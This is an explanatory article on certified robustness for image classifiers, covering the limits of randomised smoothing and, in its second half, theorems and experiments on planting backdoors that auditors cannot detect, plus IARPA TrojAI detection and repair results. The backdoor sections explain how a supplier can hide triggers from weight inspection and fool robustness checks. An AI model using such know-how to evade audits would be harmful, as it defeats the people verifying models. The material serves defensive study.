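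Randomised smoothing works for a network of any size or design, and an auditor needs only the base classifier's predictions, not its weights. Black-box queries are enough because the auditor knows that the smoothed classifier takes a vote over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise. The main drawback is computing time. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, whereas an ordinary prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

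### What dimension does to the guarantee

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget ε can change each of the n coordinates by ε, for a total ℓ2 change of ε√n. An ℓ2 radius R therefore guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ∞ budget of R/√n. For a 32×32 colour image, the radius of 1.9 covers about 8.8/255. For a 224×224 image, with n = 150,528, it covers about 1.25/255, below the usual 4/255. To reach 4/255 with 100,000 unanimous samples, the noise would need a scale of about 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white.

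Three studies from 2020 asked whether another kind of noise could do better. Each found that the dimension gets in the way, under somewhat different assumptions:

- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution but require the guarantee to hold for every possible base classifier. For a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the variance of the noise in nearly every coordinate must then grow in proportion to n.
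- *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) considers methods that use only the probability of a correct label under noise. They cannot certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ budgets that shrink more slowly than 1/√n.
- *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) assumes independent noise with the same distribution in every coordinate. The certificates then depend on n in essentially the same way as with Gaussian noise.

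Blum and colleagues' proof relies on the noise having to hide the attacker's change. If noisy copies of the original image were distinguishable from noisy copies of the altered one, a base classifier could label the two differently. An ℓ∞ attacker can make changes of length ε√n in many different directions, so the noise has to be large in all of them. Blum and colleagues conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √n is close to the best possible method of this kind.

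These theorems describe how the required noise grows, but they don't prove that smoothing cannot certify a budget of 4/255 for photographs. Blum and colleagues give an explicit constant for the total amount of noise. For 224×224 images, a budget of 4/255 and a gap of 50 percentage points between the two leading labels, this constant implies typical noise of only about 0.3 per coordinate, whereas Gaussian smoothing would need about 9. The theorem doesn't rule out smoothing with noise between those figures, but nobody has shown how to do it.

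Cohen and colleagues also point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. Copying each pixel into a b×b block, as Shafahi and colleagues did with digits, allows the noise level σ to be b times as high without hiding the picture. This keeps the ℓ∞ guarantee the same, because √n also grows by a factor of b. Higher resolution weakens the guarantee only to the extent that the classifier needs the added detail or its developers don't raise σ.

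*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* also notes that the theorems do not apply to methods that use more information about the base classifier than its votes. For example, a method could combine smoothing with facts about the network's weights.

The ℓ2 radius itself also has an upper limit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound, for noise that is symmetrical about zero, of 5/√n times the length of the noise. For Gaussian noise that length is about σ√n, so the limit is roughly 5σ in any high dimension and does not shrink as images grow. The 3.8σ radius from 100,000 unanimous samples is about three-quarters of that limit.

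### Certified accuracy on photographs

The table shows Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results on 500 ImageNet test photographs, with the best noise scale they found for each radius. The last column converts each radius to an ℓ∞ budget.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise scale (σ) | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Guaranteed ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.66/255 |
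| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0/255 |

Even the largest radius in the table guarantees only half the standard ℓ∞ budget, and only 12% of photographs reach it. Stronger noise allows larger radii but makes the photographs harder to recognise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise attributes the poor performance of smoothed classifiers in practice to base classifiers' lack of natural robustness to Gaussian noise. Developers therefore train the base classifier on noisy images or use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

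*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 86.1% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, which is enough to turn one black pixel white. The best earlier method in its comparison falls from 69.8% to 29.2% over the same range.

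The new method calculates these figures from how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network near the image, instead of counting votes. Unless a proof also limits the error of that approximation, the resulting radius is an estimate, and an attacker could look for inputs where the network differs from the approximation. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier because it makes no such approximation.

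### What a certificate leaves out

A certified accuracy of 49% means that 51% of the test photographs have no certificate at that radius. Some of them have adversarial examples within it, some were already misclassified, and others may be robust even though the method can't prove it. Each certificate also covers only one photograph. A user can compute a new one for each image, but an attacker may choose an image for which the method gives no guarantee. With smoothing, the attacker can also try to force an abstention. Cohen and colleagues note that a change just inside the certified radius can bring the vote so close to one half that a limited number of samples can't settle the prediction.

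These guarantees also do not cover changes outside the stated norm and budget. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes smoothing's guarantees as covering additive changes, meaning numbers added to the pixel values. Moving a detailed photograph one pixel to the left usually changes the pixel values by far more than the certified radius allows. A small sticker can also exceed the radius. Turning a 3×3 block of black pixels white is a change with an ℓ2 norm of 5.2, compared with the radius of 1.9 in the example.

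A certificate shows that a classifier gives the same answer on nearby images, but not that the answer is correct. If a smoothed classifier labels all 100,000 noisy copies of a panda photograph "gibbon", the certified radius is 3.8σ, the same as if it had labelled them all correctly. Certified accuracy excludes such cases only because it is measured on test images whose correct labels are known, and those labels are missing when a classifier is in use. An attacker who can exceed the perturbation budget could therefore look for an altered photograph that gets both the wrong label and a large certified radius. A user who treated the radius as a measure of trust would then be more confident in the wrong answer.

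## Vulnerabilities planted so that inspection cannot find them

A company that buys a classifier has to consider that its supplier may have planted a backdoor and tried to hide it. When the tools in Casper and colleagues' study failed to expose a style trigger, that did not show the backdoor was undetectable, because a better tool might have found it. A backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a realistic time can find it, including tests nobody has invented yet. Only a mathematical proof can establish that a backdoor is undetectable, and such proofs usually assume that some problem is too hard for computers to solve.

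### A game between supplier and auditor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines this idea precisely. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key and sells a service to applicants, telling each one which small details to change so that the classifier approves the loan. The change can differ from one applicant to the next, unlike a fixed trigger such as a white square.

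The definition compares an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor and also returns a key. It amounts to a game:

1. The supplier picks one of the two procedures at random, trains a classifier with it and hands the classifier over.
2. The auditor, who knows both procedures but not the key, runs any efficient test.
3. The auditor guesses which procedure the supplier used.

The auditor's advantage is

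|P(alarm, given a backdoor) − P(alarm, given honest training)|.

For example, an auditor who flags 60% of backdoored classifiers and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, a security setting that roughly corresponds to the length of the key. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient auditor's advantage shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ², and every other such power as λ grows.

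A planted vulnerability is black-box undetectable if auditors who see only the model's outputs cannot detect it. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because even auditors who have the weights cannot detect the vulnerability.

### Two theorems

Goldwasser and colleagues proved one main result of each kind.

| | Signature theorem | Lattice theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers covered | Any | Random-feature networks with one hidden layer |
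| What the auditor may see | Outputs only | Weights, training data and outputs |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Can an outsider who has seen altered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes |

A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If so, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. In a simplified version without real signatures, a given input sets off the backdoor with probability 2^−λ. With the paper's example of λ = 2,048, this is below 10^−616, so random testing would almost certainly never find such an input.

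An auditor who can read the weights might still notice that the network contains a signature checker, and could then reject the network without seeing it fail.

The lattice theorem rules out even that kind of inspection, but only for random-feature networks, where the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the output layer. The supplier can run the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A similar theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

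These guarantees describe what happens as problems grow, and can be weak at any particular size. The lattice theorem allows the planted change to be confined to n^c of an input's n coordinates, for any fixed c above zero. With c = 0.1 and a 224×224 colour image, that would be about three coordinates, which can be chosen in only about 6×10^14 ways, few enough for a determined auditor to search. The theorem does not establish how many coordinates a supplier would need in practice.

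### The lattice assumption

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in many dimensions. The lattice theorem assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve both of these problems, even approximately, for every lattice with whole-number coordinates: estimating the length of the shortest step between grid points, and finding a full set of short independent steps.

Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity that an algorithm might exploit. A fast quantum algorithm for these lattices alone would not refute the assumption, because it could fail on others.

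An efficient quantum algorithm for both problems on arbitrary lattices would refute the assumption that supports the lattice theorem. Even then, auditors would need a test that finds the backdoor. The signature theorem requires only one-way functions and does not depend on lattices.

### A classifier that looks robust

Suppose a training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples within some perturbation budget. If a supplier could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method's output, the supplier could deliver a classifier in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. An efficient test that passes 99% of the robust classifiers would have to pass almost exactly 99% of the backdoored ones, because a noticeable difference in pass rates would make the backdoor detectable.

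Running attacks is one such test. An attacker without the key to the signature backdoor would measure the same robust accuracy as on the honest classifier, but the true accuracy would be zero at any perturbation budget large enough to allow the planted changes.

A certificate for a particular image remains valid, because a proof about a network holds regardless of who trained it. If a correct verifier proves that no change within the budget alters the label of a panda photograph, no key can alter the label within that budget either.

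White-box undetectability limits how often an efficient verifier can certify images. Suppose the key can change any image's label with a perturbation within the budget. A correct verifier then never certifies an image on the backdoored network. If it often certified images on honest networks from the same training method, an auditor could tell the two apart by checking whether the verifier certified any images. An efficient verifier must therefore nearly always fail on the honest networks too, even if they are robust. This limit does not apply to budgets too small for the planted change, or to a complete verifier that can take exponential time.

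Randomised smoothing avoids the limit because it certifies a different classifier from the one the supplier delivered, one that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar averaging method for models that output a number. They prove that the averaged model resists small input changes whatever the supplier did, but it is accurate only if the true answers vary smoothly with the input. The user also has to know roughly how large a change triggers the backdoor. A supplier who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger change, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version of the signature backdoor that survives the noise.

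*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness. A supplier who wants one photograph misclassified can corrupt the classifier's answers throughout the area around it, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. Noisy copies of the photograph then agree on the wrong label, and the smoothed classifier can receive a valid certificate for that label.

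### Which networks the theorems cover

Random-feature networks are very different from the deep networks that classify photographs, and they may not be robust even without a backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Because the backdoor is undetectable, the same attack must work about as well on honestly trained networks of this type; otherwise, it would reveal the backdoor. The lattice theorem therefore does not give an example of a backdoored network that passes for a robust one. The signature theorem could give one if someone first had a robust classifier, but this would work only against auditors who cannot see the weights.

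Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be hidden in some deeper networks even from an auditor who can inspect the weights. The backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even unlimited computing time would give the auditor little advantage in telling a backdoored network from a clean one. It also creates a different kind of vulnerability, in which the key holder can alter an image substantially while the network's output hardly changes. Finding such a pair of images without the key is provably hard under standard assumptions about lattices.

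The theorem requires a first layer of fixed random weights that reduces the number of dimensions, followed by layers that never reduce it further. Ordinary classifiers do not meet these conditions because they end by reducing hundreds of activations to a few scores, such as ten for CIFAR-10. The researchers therefore demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns 28×28 pictures of clothing into lists of numbers instead of labels.

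Bogdanov and colleagues bound the auditor's advantage at roughly √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs and m the number of outputs of the first layer. In the demonstration, n = 784 and m = 256, which gives 0.57 even before constants and logarithmic factors. The bound guarantees little for a network of that size, although the backdoor may be harder to detect than the bound implies. They leave a precise estimate to future work.

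*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, but defines it by comparison with a copy of the network that has noise added to its weights. The backdoor also lowered accuracy by up to 9 points, and a loss that large could alert an auditor who knew what accuracy to expect.

### Checking the training

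An auditor who cannot find a backdoor in the finished network could check how the supplier trained the network. In the lattice theorem, the supplier cheats only in choosing the random numbers. A client could supply those numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training method with them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only when the client has chosen the method and data and is buying only computing power. A client who relies on the supplier's expertise has no agreed method to check against.

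Training the delivered network a little further takes less computation than training a new one, but it may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, making it only modestly larger, so that it gives the same answers but further gradient training never changes it. A client who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious, but the backdoor would remain.

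### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their method builds on a 1980s technique for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of the sum, and is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To find 37 + 85, a user could pick a random number, such as 20, and have the program compute 37 + 20 and 85 − 20. The user would then have it add the two results, which should be 57 and 65, to get 22. Each of the three answers is wrong 15% of the time, so all three are correct at least 55% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 37 + 85 wrong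 when asked directly.

A user can apply this idea to a classifier by replacing the suspicious input with several random ones whose correct answers together determine the answer to the original. Each random input looks like ordinary data, so an accurate classifier probably classifies it correctly. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, uses only inputs close to the original, where the supplier may have corrupted the answers.

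The method requires no access to the weights and assumes nothing about the supplier's model that the user cannot check, but the true answers must follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function dominated by a few simple components, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs follow such a pattern. There is no known rule for working out the label of a panda picture from the labels of random photographs, as there is for working out a sum from other sums. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

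Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask more generally when defence is possible. In their version of the game, the trigger is a random input, so the attacker cannot choose one that suits the attack. If the defender has unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is as hard as learning it from examples. With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning. It is still impossible, however, for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that nobody can work out from its code what it does.

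Unlike Christiano and colleagues, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the true answers. They also accept a method whose answers are accurate on average and essentially the same with or without a backdoor, whereas Christiano and colleagues in effect require the defender to recover the original function's answer. The impossibility result is probably relevant to neural networks as a whole, because a large enough network can compute anything a digital circuit can. It does not show that defence is impossible for the much smaller set of networks that ordinary training produces.

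### What detectors found in practice

The US intelligence research agency IARPA tested practical defences in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. In competitive rounds, research teams built detectors and ran them on mixtures of clean and backdoored models that the organisers kept secret. The first round used image classifiers, and later ones covered language, object detection, games and malware. In the programme's final report, published in January 2026, Reese and colleagues identify two main strategies.

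Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model. A program summarises each layer with figures such as the average and spread of the weights and the eigenvalues. A simple classifier then learns from labelled examples to separate clean models from backdoored ones.

The table shows results for one team's weight analysis in seven of the later rounds. The detection score is the chance that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The cross-entropy measures how far the detector's probabilities were from the truth, and lower is better. A detector that always gave a probability of 50% would get 0.69.

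| Round | Type of model | Detection score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Language | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

None of these rounds used image classifiers. The closest task is object detection, where the method did much worse than in most other rounds and its probabilities were barely better than always answering 50%. In round 18, they were worse than that, because the detector sometimes gave a high probability to the wrong answer. Such a detector could badly mislead an auditor deciding whether to accept a particular model, even though it ranks models better than chance.

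The high scores show that backdoors planted by the organisers' methods often leave traces in the weights. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern backdoors designed to leave no traces that an efficient test can find. A detector trained on the organisers' backdoors may miss backdoors of this kind.

Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs larger changes that stand out. But larger models also produce more statistics for the detector to learn from, which makes overfitting more likely when there are few example models, so a shortage of examples may explain part of the decline. Auditors face much the same problem under either explanation, since few people have a large collection of clean and backdoored copies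 of the model they are examining.

The other strategy, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour. For each label, a program searches for a small change that makes the model give that label to many different images. Suppose most labels require a patch of about 400 pixels, but a nine-pixel patch makes the model label almost any image "frog". The model may then have a backdoor for "frog", and the nine-pixel patch is a guess at its trigger.

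Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models, although it takes far more computing time. It can produce a trigger that anyone can test, whereas weight analysis can only raise the suspicion that a backdoor exists. But the search has to look for the right kind of change. A search for a small patch could miss a backdoor that responds to an overall style, or one whose key produces a different change for every image.

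### Incomplete removal

In its final year, the programme added rounds in which teams tried to repair backdoored models. The organisers scored each repair with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = [(A₀ − A₁) / A₀] × (C₁ / C₀),

where A is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack succeeds, C is accuracy on clean inputs, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Removing the backdoor completely with no loss of accuracy would give 1.

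The best fidelity on a leaderboard for language models from late 2024 was 0.52. For these models, the organisers replaced accuracy with the score on a general knowledge test. Reese and colleagues conclude that repairs can reduce the threat, but that nobody knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance.

A repair with high fidelity can still leave a usable attack. In the example with a fidelity of 0.86, the trigger still works on 9% of inputs, so an attacker who could keep submitting new photographs would need only about 11 on average. The measure also covers only the trigger that the organisers planted. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot calculate the trigger's success rate before or after the repair.

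### Backdoors that nobody planted

TrojAI's researchers also found backdoors in models that nobody had tampered with. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and attribute them to shortcuts that models learn from their training data. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in meadows may learn to associate grass with the label "cow". An attacker could exploit the grass much like a trigger inserted on purpose.

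Natural backdoors, which nobody planted, make detectors harder to judge. If trigger inversion finds a patch of grass that makes a model classify other animals as cows, the test counts this as a false alarm when the organisers planted nothing in that model. But the patch still causes misclassifications, and a user would want to know about it. Some of the programme's methods may therefore also help find and fix ordinary flaws.

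For an auditor deciding whether the classifier is safe to use, a natural trigger that works on most photographs is as serious as a planted one. But finding a trigger is only weak evidence that the supplier did something wrong, because honest training can produce one too.
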